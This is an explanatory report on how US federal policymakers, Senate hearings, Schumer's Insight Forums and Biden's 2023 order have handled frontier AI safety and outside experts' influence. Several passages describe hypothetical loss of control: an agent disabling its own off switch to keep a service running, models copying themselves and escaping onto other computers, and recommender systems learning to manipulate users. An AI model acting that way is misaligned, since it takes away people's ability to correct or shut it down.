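# How US federal policymakers have discussed frontier AI safety since 2023, and the part outside experts have played

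## Who makes federal AI policy, and how outsiders reach them

Frontier AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, whether from people misusing a model or from the model's own behaviour. US federal policymakers took up the subject in earnest in 2023. Since then the White House, federal agencies and Congress have disagreed about how serious the danger is and whether the government should test the models, restrict them or leave the companies alone.

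Much of the relevant knowledge sits outside government, in AI companies, universities and policy organisations (think tanks, research institutes and advocacy groups that try to inform or change policy). Officials therefore turn to outside experts (researchers, analysts and company specialists who advise them without holding a federal post). These advisers usually have an interest in the outcome. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper on technology regulation, argues that lawmakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant technology companies with a stake in the answer. Policy organisations also have a stake in particular laws and in their standing with funders.

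### Frontier AI and its risks

The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan office that briefs Congress, defines frontier models in *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) as the most advanced foundation models. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and usable for many purposes. "Frontier" is a relative term, so a model that led the field in 2023 no longer counts.

A law needs a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most advanced". The think tank Third Way notes that laws most often set a threshold for compute, the number of computing operations used in training. A developer can estimate that number in advance, which makes the test easy to apply, but it measures a model's abilities only indirectly. Under President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, the director of the National Security Agency instead designates a "covered frontier model" based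 on classified tests of its cyber abilities, so outsiders cannot see what the threshold is.

Federal officials return most often to three dangers.

Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that 32 House members from both parties wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, about AI models that find software flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. A criminal could use such a model to find an unknown flaw in the software behind a hospital's network and write code to exploit it before the vendor has a patch.

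One biological weapons risk is that someone with little laboratory training tries to make a dangerous virus and a model corrects their mistakes, much as an experienced virologist would. Specialists use "uplift" to mean how much more the person can do with the model than with a search engine and textbooks.

**Loss of control** means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, if a company tells an AI agent to keep an online service running no matter what, the agent might disable its own off switch, because being shut down would mean failing at the task. More generally, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 that a goal that implies the system's own continued operation amounts to "a survival objective".

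*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements from American and Chinese officials and experts, including Bengio's testimony. The collection shows that ideas about extreme AI risks had reached senators and congressional witnesses by 2024. It provides little evidence of how many policymakers believed them, because Wasil and Durgin looked for people who acknowledged such risks.

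Policymakers have not given the three dangers equal attention either. Trump's 2026 order deals almost entirely with cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security. Safety was the concern of President Biden's 2023 executive order.

### What each branch can do

A president can act fastest, through executive orders. These are written instructions to federal agencies, and they need no vote. But they create no new legal powers or funding, and the next president can cancel them. Biden signed his main AI order on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises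 a licensing requirement. It also directs agencies to work within existing law and available appropriations, which, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, left it unclear how the Treasury would pay for a new clearinghouse for software flaws. A president can do more where a statute already gives an agency power over companies, as export control law does.

Agencies can issue guidance or binding rules. Guidance sets out what an agency recommends or how it interprets the law, and ignoring a recommendation is not itself illegal. A binding rule has the same force as a statute, but an agency can write one only where Congress has delegated the authority, as the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains. Congress had not delegated authority to regulate AI in general by April 2026, according to a CRS summary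 that a blog reposted as *From CRS* (2026). Agencies have mostly relied on voluntary testing, partnerships with companies and powers they already held.

Congress can change all of this by statute, though a bill must pass both chambers and then needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on a particular rule. It can overturn a new rule by a fast-track resolution, which also needs the president's signature or an override. Committees can hold hearings, which don't change the law but put statements on the public record and give legislators a reason to learn the subject.

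A few bodies recur throughout this report. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president. The Commerce Department administers most controls on technology exports and contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards, nearly all voluntary. NIST also houses the government's AI testing centre, called CAISI until autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence service, contributes classified knowledge of cyber attacks. In Congress, the Senate Commerce Committee handles bills on NIST and on technology generally. The Senate Judiciary Committee handles matters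 involving the courts and legal liability, and in 2023 it heard testimony from Bengio and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

### How outsiders reach officials

Outside experts have six main channels, and these differ in how much they leave behind for anyone who later wants to know what happened.

| Channel | What the outsider does | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|
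| Testimony | Gives a committee a written statement and answers its questions | The statement and a recording or transcript |
| Private meetings | Briefs officials, legislators or their staff | Often nothing; sometimes a guest list or a press report |
| Staff placements | Works in a federal office for a fixed term, on a fellowship or loan | The person's name and host office, seldom what they worked on |
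| Written comments | Answers an agency's published notice | The comment itself, in the docket (the agency's public file) |
| Model legal text | Drafts clauses that a legislator or agency can copy | The draft, if its author publishes it |
| Campaigns | Tries to move voters, and officials through them, with open letters, advertising or election spending | The letters and adverts, and part of the spending |

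Well-resourced groups use several channels together. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Companies can also influence policy without contacting officials. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, the political scientist Dür (2008) describes how officials may shape a policy around how business is likely to respond, for example where it will invest. This kind of influence leaves no record of meetings or letters.

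### Requests for comment and binding rules

Written comments are the channel open to anyone, and their legal weight depends on the kind of notice they answer.

Agencies invite outside views through requests for comment, also called requests for information (RFIs). NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is typical. CAISI published it on 8 January 2026 and gave the public until 9 March to answer questions under five headings, marking nine questions as priorities for people short of time. The notice covers the risk that security failures could help someone develop biological or other weapons, and the risk of models that "pursue misaligned objectives". NIST said it would consider every relevant comment and post it without redaction. It said only that responses "may inform" its work, and did not promise to reply to anyone or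 to produce a particular document. No statute required it to do either. Draft guidance works in much the same way. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about how to measure uplift, and it can use or discard what it receives.

Agencies make binding rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and names the statute that gives it authority. It typically allows at least 30 days for comments, which it must consider. When it publishes the final rule, it must explain the rule's basis and answer the significant comments. Significant comments are, roughly, those that could change the decision if they were correct.

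The Act's text requires only that the agency consider comments. Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that the courts created the duty to answer them. Judges had long treated an agency's silence on an important objection as a sign that a rule was arbitrary, and in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers* (2015) the Supreme Court described responding to comments as a procedural duty under the Act itself.

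Courts can block a rule if the agency fails to respond properly to comments. The Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) concerned an air pollution plan for 23 states. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had chosen pollution controls based on what would be cost-effective if all 23 took part. Commenters asked how that calculation would change if some states dropped out. The agency replied that the plan would still apply to the remaining states, which did not answer the question. Twelve states, which accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions the plan was meant to address, did drop out. The justices voted five to four to put the rule on hold for the challengers while the litigation continued, because the EPA had given no reasoned response. In another case, cited by the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2024), a court went further and threw out a Securities and Exchange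 Commission (SEC) rule on share buybacks, partly because the commission had failed to respond to comments.

The threat of a lawsuit explains how organised groups write their comments. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which these groups filed enormous comments, apparently to build a record for later lawsuits, while individuals mostly sent mass-produced letters with little new information. Someone commenting on a request for information can't use that threat, because the request doesn't end in a rule that a court could strike down.

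Even in rulemaking, an agency must answer comments but can reject them. Agencies can also skip the procedure. The Act exempts guidance, grants and contracts, and military and foreign affairs functions, and it lets an agency proceed without comments for "good cause", which courts have treated as meant for emergencies. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) argue in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that the administration has stretched these exceptions. They cite the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that agencies issued about 31 percent of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025 without notice and comment. That share alone does not show a change, since every administration uses the exceptions. The military and foreign affairs exception could matter for frontier AI because security agencies handle so much of the policy, although a federal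 district court refused in 2026 to read it broadly in an immigration case.

### How to judge influence

An expert influenced a policy if the policy would have been different, come later, or not come at all had the expert stayed silent. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened, but four kinds of evidence bear on the question, and they vary a good deal in strength.

The strongest evidence that an outside group influenced a policy is matching text. If an organisation proposes an unusual phrase or a particular number that later appears in the official document, someone probably copied it. The more distinctive the phrase or number, the stronger the evidence. A group that asks for companies to report incidents within 72 hours, and gets it, has a weak claim to influence, because that deadline is already common in incident-reporting law and the drafters could have taken it from there.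 An odd figure that appears in only one earlier proposal is much stronger evidence.

A citation in a government document is good evidence that an official knew of the work, but poor evidence that the work changed anything. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in roughly two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study and reports Love's explanation that agencies cite comments, including many they reject, to build a record that will stand up in court. Citations can still be informative in large numbers. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) used them to study how the SEC treated comments from members of Congress between 2010 and 2022, and found that a comment's quality mattered more than whether its author chaired a committee.

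Participants' own accounts are weaker evidence of influence. Advocates tend to overstate their influence to impress members and funders, while officials tend to understate it to appear independent. Dür adds that groups sometimes play down their success to avoid provoking opponents, and that people remember events as neater than they were. In European trade policy, campaign groups complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the influence of campaign groups. An account is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, or when an official and an advocate independently describe events the same way.

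Timing alone is the weakest of the four. It can rule out influence, since a proposal published after a decision did not cause it, but it can rarely establish influence. Trump's order, OpenAI's blueprint, Altman's meetings in Congress and the draft of a major House bill all came in the first days of June 2026, and the dates alone fit several incompatible accounts of which led to which.

A match between what a group asked for and what the government did does not show that the group had influence. Suppose forty organisations urge an agency to spend more on testing AI models, and the agency does so. All forty can report success, but perhaps none of them made a difference, because the agency's head already wanted the money or a frightening incident had persuaded everyone at once. Officials also choose whom to consult, and they may invite an expert precisely because the expert already agrees with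 them. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the same caution about industry, that a rule that suits a company does not by itself prove the company captured the regulator.

Their own study has a further difficulty that is particular to AI. They gathered 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI and analysed the 2,664 that remained after removing very short and duplicate ones. They could measure what evidence each kind of commenter supplied, but could not test its effect because many of the notices had led to no regulation with which to compare the comments.

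The comparison can also understate a group's influence. A group that loses may have prevented an outcome it would have liked even less, and one that seems idle while a bill is debated may have helped decide months earlier what the bill would cover. Dür concludes that matching requests to outcomes tends to overstate influence, while tracing each step from a request to a decision tends to understate it because much of the contact happens in private. He recommends using both methods.

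## The Senate's hearings and closed forums of 2023

In 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held public hearings on frontier AI, and Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, brought more than 150 people into nine closed meetings. Some of the same experts spoke at both. After the first two hearings, two senators proposed that the government license the most capable models, but the roadmap that came out of the closed meetings did not include licensing.

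### The first hearing

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. On 16 May 2023 Blumenthal opened their first AI hearing with a recording of his voice, cloned by software from his speeches, reading words written by ChatGPT. He then said Congress could make companies test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. It could also ban some uses and hold companies liable for harm. His opening list did not include a licence or a new agency, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

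A few minutes later, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities". When Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors would check that it had passed. Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted the licence for later systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and not for the models of 2023.

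Gary Marcus, an emeritus psychology professor at New York University who had founded AI companies, was more worried about the systems people were already using. He described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. He expected people to use such systems to sway elections and manipulate markets. Marcus wanted a safety review before any wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. The company would have to argue that the benefits outweighed the harms, and outside scientists would judge the argument. He also wanted an agency that could recall products, and public money for research into trustworthy models.

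Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, disagreed with both men. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules where the potential harm was greatest, and not the underlying technology. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked her whether a new agency should regulate the technology. "I don't think so," she said, later adding that existing regulators could deal with real risks without the delay of creating an agency. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, which she conceded. Hirono also objected that the same model can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud, so it was hard to see how a regulator would sort models by use.

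Graham was the most enthusiastic about licensing. He said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and he wanted an agency with the same power over AI. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

Much of the questioning was about other things. Hawley asked about elections and targeted advertising, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee about songwriters' rights, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota about fake polling places and local newspapers. One exchange shows how unfamiliar the idea of catastrophe still was. Blumenthal quoted an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied about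 jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment, and that Altman had not told the senators what it was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways, but he didn't describe any.

### Would a licence shut out rivals?

When a company chief asks the government to license his industry, people may suspect that he wants to keep competitors out. Getting a licence would mean paying for tests, auditors and lawyers. OpenAI could spread those costs over its many customers, while a start-up, or volunteers who give their model away, might not be able to afford them. Axios reported in December 2023 that it kept hearing a related complaint, that talk of doomsday was partly a fear tactic to entrench the bigger companies.

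Altman's partial answer was to require the licence only above a threshold, and he told the senators that a new law should not stop small companies, open-source developers or researchers working at a smaller scale. How much this protects them depends on where the threshold is set and whether anyone changes it. As computing gets cheaper, a small company can later reach a level that only the leaders could reach in 2023.

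The witnesses' positions don't fit the charge well. Marcus had no frontier model to protect and told the senators not to trust the companies, yet he wanted a stricter scheme than Altman did. The academics Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who testified in July, also supported licences. IBM, which could easily have afforded a licence, opposed a new agency. These positions don't settle what Altman's motives were, but they show that support for licensing didn't depend on them.

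Altman later changed his position. In May 2025 he and other executives urged the Senate Commerce Committee to take a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called a "notable shift in posture" for some of them. Fortune (2025) also contrasted the hearing with his earlier call for a licensing agency. Neither reading of his 2023 position easily explains the change. Whether he wanted licences for safety or to shut out rivals, he had more reason to want them in 2025, when models were far more capable and rivals more numerous. Perhaps Altman asked each time for roughly what he thought Washington would accept.

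### The second hearing

By 25 July 2023, Blumenthal was proposing more. He told the subcommittee he had concluded that the country needed "some kind of regulatory agency" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He now wanted licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, and testing by outsiders or, preferably, by the new agency. He also wanted the agency to fund research on countermeasures against AI systems that escape human control.

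The most likely public source of this change is the May hearing, where Altman, Marcus and Graham all argued for an agency that grants licences. The change may also have come from private meetings. In May Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for also meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do", and the public record doesn't include those conversations.

The three July witnesses spoke much more directly about catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic focused on biological weapons. He said that some steps in making them require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, which helps protect the public. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether AI could supply that knowledge. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he testified that the tools of 2023 could fill in some of the missing steps, though incompletely and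 unreliably. Extrapolating from that, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two or three years. His opening statement gave no figures from the study, so the senators had little basis for judging the extrapolation. He said that Anthropic had briefed a number of government officials, all of whom found the results "disquieting".

Amodei asked the government to secure the supply chain for AI, from chip-making equipment to the trained models on companies' servers. He also wanted new models to have to pass safety tests before release, including some run by third parties and by government national security experts. Because nobody yet knew how to test reliably, he asked Congress to fund research on measurement, including at NIST.

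Bengio's main concern was loss of control. He and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. A timeline of a few years worried him because reducing the threats would take longer. He proposed licences for people and organisations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm. Because current methods were "not demonstrably safe", he wanted much faster research on AI safety, with funding to match what the world spends on making AI more capable. He also wanted secure laboratories under multilateral oversight to work on defences against rogue AI, since no regulation would be perfect. Asked about elections, he said governments could stop companies from releasing more large pre-trained models to the public, because anyone can cheaply retrain such a model for uses such as propaganda.

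Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained how control might fail. A machine that pursues a badly specified goal can do damage by achieving it, as King Midas did when everything he touched turned to gold. Russell gave the example of social media, where companies trained algorithms to maximise clicks and the algorithms learned to do it by manipulating users. He said the problem is harder with large language models, because they learn by imitating people and their developers don't know what goals the models pick up.

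Russell supported licences, outside testing and a national agency. He also said developers should have to build in a kill switch that activates if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself. Altman had proposed testing for self-copying before release, and Russell's switch would stop a model that passed such a test but later copied itself anyway. Russell also wanted the government to force companies to withdraw models that break the rules, whether by defaming someone or by helping terrorists build a biological weapon. To trace AI-written text, he described a scheme in which companies would keep an encrypted copy of everything their models produce. A social media platform could then check whether a post was machine-written without seeing anyone's private conversations.

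Blumenthal called the warnings a siren, but he opened the questioning by asking all three witnesses about threats to the 2024 election. Hawley used his first round to ask Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, which press reports put at $300 million for at least 10 percent of the company. He worried that a few corporations would control the technology and use it to capture people's attention.

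Accounts of the Senate Judiciary hearing on July 25, 2023 emphasized different concerns. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI regulation, praised the "substantive discussion of existential risks". Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed supply chains, the offshoring of AI jobs and the role of Big Tech in smaller AI firms. Hawley could connect these concerns to workers and consumers, whom he had named among his priorities in his opening remarks.

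### Who testified, and what senators took from them

The subcommittee held six AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024. The later ones covered legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then went through the testimony statement by statement, usually in passages of about three lines, and grouped the passages into recurring themes.

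Leach concludes that witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". In her text she counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, but her appendix lists 21 people. She labels eight of them simply as technology industry and five more as partly or formerly so. Whether to count those five matters, because they include Marcus and Bengio, who were among the harshest critics of the companies. The list also has three media executives and a state election official, but nobody from a trade union, a civil rights organisation or an environmental group.

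Leach found that industry witnesses put forward three ideas that senators shared: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead because they carry American values. In her account, these ideas made strong regulation look pointless or unpatriotic. Blumenthal, for instance, told the July hearing that he did not think a pause in AI development was "going to happen", although both Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter calling for one.

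Leach's evidence that senators took these ideas from industry is weaker. She contrasts Altman, who said in May that AI could not yet help cure cancer, with Blumenthal, who in July listed curing cancer among its productive uses. But Blumenthal had already spoken of "the promises of curing cancer" in May, before Altman testified. Leach also pairs an executive of the chip company NVIDIA, who said the AI genie was out of the bottle, with Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image, but Booker used it in May and the executive in September. The quotations show that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but not who persuaded whom, and Leach doesn't report how often each theme came up.

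Leach also underrates what the senators were prepared to do, writing that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow the technology or limit the companies' power. Blumenthal was asking for a licensing regime at the time, and an agency that can refuse a licence can do both.

### Schumer's Insight Forums

Schumer thought committee hearings were too slow and narrow for AI. In June 2023 he promised a series of "AI Insight Forums" instead (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). He ran them with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later explained that AI did not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction. They also wanted debate between experts who seldom met.

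In the Judiciary hearings, each senator had seven minutes to question witnesses on camera. At the forums, the four hosts moderated a discussion among about fifteen to thirty guests while other senators and their staff listened. The hosts kept out the press and the public, but later published the guest lists, links to many of the participants' written statements and a paragraph summarising each meeting. Outsiders have to rely on interviews for the discussion itself.

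Mike Capps, who runs the AI company Howso and attended the seventh forum, defended the secrecy. In *2023's most pleasant surprise*, he told Lazzaro (2023) that the senators had no reason to perform without cameras and that their questions were well informed. He also saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes. Staff do most of the drafting in Congress, so they may have been a more important audience than the senators.

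The first forum, on 13 September, drew the most attention. More than 65 of the 100 senators came to hear Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and others, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer's first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators*. Participants debated whether to create a new AI agency or rely on existing ones. Rounds suggested that several agencies could share a pool of AI specialists, which would give them expertise without a new regulator. The hosts' summary records agreement only on the much vaguer point that government should foster innovation and set "appropriate guardrails".

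Critics objected to the guest list. Of the 31 people on the official list for the first meeting, 15 worked for technology companies, and the others included the presidents of three unions and the heads of two civil rights organisations. Lazzaro was therefore wrong to write that the meeting consisted only of powerful technology executives. The imbalance was greater at the ninth forum, on national security, where Miller counted two civil society groups and one union among 21 participants. Most of the technology companies there asked for more government spending on AI and could expect to receive some of it. Matthew Biggs, the union's president, reminded them that they were talking about billions of dollars of taxpayers' money.

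The companies had more seats than any other group, but the hosts also invited people who would contradict them. It's harder to know whom the senators listened to. Company chiefs can easily get a meeting with a senator, so a seat at a forum may have mattered much more to a civil rights group or a university researcher.

### The eighth forum

The four hosts devoted one forum, on 6 December, to long-term risks and what Schumer called "doomsday scenarios". Miller lists only two other senators who attended any of it, though staff and guests filled the room.

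Schumer began by asking each of the 17 participants to take thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities that AGI would end in disaster and that it would go well. AI researchers had traded such numbers for years, but some participants found it surreal to hear the question from the Senate majority leader.

Malo Bourgon, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control, gave a p(doom) in double digits. He saw little point in a precise number, telling Miller that the odds of a coin toss and of Russian roulette were both "unacceptably high". In a written statement that he shared with Axios beforehand, he predicted that developers would soon build systems that surpass people at most tasks. He compared existing systems to black boxes because their developers cannot explain what happens inside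 them. He expected "loss-of-control scenarios" if developers built smarter-than-human AI without understanding it much better.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, did not accept that the danger was established. She put her p(doom) for AGI in the same range as for other hypothetical risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Before the forum, she had warned that many people now believed "God-like AI" was near and that policymakers felt compelled to act. She feared that dogmatic stories would hinder good-faith work on possible risks.

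Omaar's comparison is useful because the physicists could answer the worry. Cosmic rays with more energy than any accelerator can produce have struck the Earth and the stars for billions of years, and both are still here. There is no similar track record for machines smarter than people. That doesn't make disaster likely, but it means a very low estimate needs an argument, just as Bourgon's high one does. His estimate depended heavily on the forecast that such machines were coming soon, so a participant who rejected the forecast could reasonably reject the urgency too.

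Russell refused to give a number. He said that doom was "a decision problem" and not something to predict like the weather, because the outcome depended on what governments and companies chose to do. He also told Miller that several people had answered zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. This is one participant's account of his opponents, and money does not explain everyone's view. The chiefs of Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sent staff to the forum, had warned the Senate about severe harm earlier that year. Russell's stronger argument was that a sceptic could dismiss the risk by explaining how to keep control of a more intelligent machine, which he said nobody in the room offered to do.

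The participants also discussed whether companies were raising alarms to win rules that would shut out competitors. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly dismissed the idea. The dismissal is weak evidence because two of the suspected companies were there, though the guests also included the investors Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, who had strong reasons to make the accusation.

Several people argued that the Senate should concentrate on harm that AI was already doing. Okezue Bell, president of the technology group Fidutam, named discrimination and disinformation. He thought such problems could "snowball" into much larger ones, and that dealing with them early would also reduce the long-term danger. The hosts' summary records a similar argument, that work on short-term harms builds the institutions needed for long-term ones. This is plausible for some measures, since an agency that knows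 how to audit a model for bias has staff, legal powers and access that it could also use to test for dangerous abilities. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a model's resistance to correction, unlike discrimination against its users, might not show until it is too late.

The Senate's 2023 hearings and forums give little support to other critics' stronger claim that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. The hosts devoted one of the nine forums to catastrophic risk, and others to jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and the use of AI in areas such as housing and health care. The Judiciary senators kept returning to elections and consumers even when witnesses wanted to discuss biological weapons. Leach also thinks the hearings neglected present harms, but she mostly blames promises of future benefits.

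### The licensing framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law in early September 2023, before the forums began. It proposed an independent oversight body to run a licensing scheme. Companies would have to register with the body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against capture by the industry. The framework also called for legal liability, export controls, and protections for consumers and children.

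Much of this resembles what the witnesses had requested. Altman had proposed the licence, the tests before release and the audits in his answer to Kennedy, and Amodei and Bengio had asked for much the same in July. The ideas are not distinctive enough to trace to one person, but Blumenthal's statements show when he took up licensing. He left it out of his opening list in May, included it in July and published it in September, after hearing four witnesses recommend it.

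The witnesses influenced Blumenthal's position on liability less than he suggested. Section 230 is a 1996 law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. In July Blumenthal said that, "based on that feedback" from earlier panels, he and Hawley had introduced a bill to deny AI companies that protection. But he had already called Section 230 a past mistake in May, in his opening statement. The witnesses' agreement may have helped him win support for that view.

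The subcommittee considered legislation at its third hearing, on 12 September. The witnesses were Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of NVIDIA and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). Attention then moved to Schumer's first forum, which took place the next day.

### The roadmap

Schumer's group published its roadmap in May 2024. The roadmap covers topics from copyright to space debris, and its sections on risk and national security were the most likely to address the witnesses' warnings about catastrophe.

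| What the risk witnesses asked for | Who asked | What the four senators wrote |
|---|---|---|
| A licence for powerful models | Altman, Marcus, Bengio, Russell | Nothing on licences or a licensing agency |
| Compulsory tests before release | Altman, Marcus, Amodei | Committees should work out when such a requirement would be justified |
| Independent audits | Altman, Amodei, Bengio | Committees should support auditing standards |
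| Power to recall or shut off a model | Marcus, Russell | Nothing |
| Limits on public release of large models | Bengio | Committees should study the effects of open and closed release |
| Secure chips and models | Amodei | Committees should consider new export control powers and security mechanisms on chips |
| Money for testing and safety research | Marcus, Amodei, Bengio | Fund NIST, its AI Safety Institute and a national research computing resource |

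The requests for money did much better than the requests for restrictions. The bipartisan group of four senators encouraged companies to test their models and not to release any that failed industry standards, but proposed no penalty for ignoring this. They asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and how large the risks would be, and then develop a policy. This left every decision for later, but it was some progress for people like Bourgon. A year earlier, Blumenthal had taken Altman's warning about extinction to be about jobs.

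The senators chose to define a risky model by what it can do, with other measures as stand-ins where nobody can test its abilities directly. Forum participants had offered them several methods, including definitions based on the computation used in training and on what people use the model for. Altman had proposed a capability threshold in May 2023, while IBM had argued for rules based on use. Many others favoured capabilities by the time of the decision, so the senators' agreement with Altman is weak evidence that he persuaded anyone.

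The roadmap's largest figure, its call for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI innovation, is much easier to trace. The senators took it from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had chaired. Schmidt spoke at two forums, and everyone at the second forum endorsed the commission's spending levels, so the roadmap and the forum match on both the number and its source. But Congress had created the commission, so its figure already carried official weight before the forums began.

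The roadmap is also evidence against the claim that concern about catastrophe had crowded out concern about present harms. If it had, the senators should have been bolder about catastrophe than about discrimination, but they were cautious about both. On bias, they acknowledged that "some have concerns" and encouraged committees to explore how AI affects different parts of the population.

The forums' format helps to explain the caution. The hosts invited people who disagreed and then looked for "areas of consensus". At the eighth forum, estimates of the chance of doom ranged from zero to double digits, and the participants agreed mostly on more research and collaboration. Almost any group of experts will endorse more research, since it restricts nobody and some of them will receive the money. Blumenthal and Hawley, whereas the forums sought wide consensus, needed only each other's agreement,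 and most of their early witnesses favoured licences.

Neither document was binding. Unlike a committee, Schumer's group could not send a bill to the Senate floor, and after the last forum Rounds told reporters that it was "time for the committees to actually step in". That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a licensing or testing requirement for frontier models. Blumenthal and Hawley later introduced a bill on testing advanced AI.

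## Biden's 2023 executive order and its compute threshold

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The order followed meetings with chief executives and a set of voluntary promises from their companies. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the federal government, helped draft the order. Trump revoked it before the Commerce Department had turned the reporting requirement into a permanent rule.

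### The voluntary commitments

On 4 May 2023, twelve days before Sam Altman testified to the Senate, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. According to the White House readout (2023), they discussed how open the companies should be about their systems and how to evaluate them and protect them from attackers. Biden dropped in and told the executives he hoped they could "educate us as to what you think is most needed", according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. The readout doesn't give any executive's answer.

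Biden also met AI researchers in San Francisco in June, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July. The companies had a further meeting about cybersecurity, at their own request. These details come from a White House fact sheet of 21 July, which the policy archive AGORA holds as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

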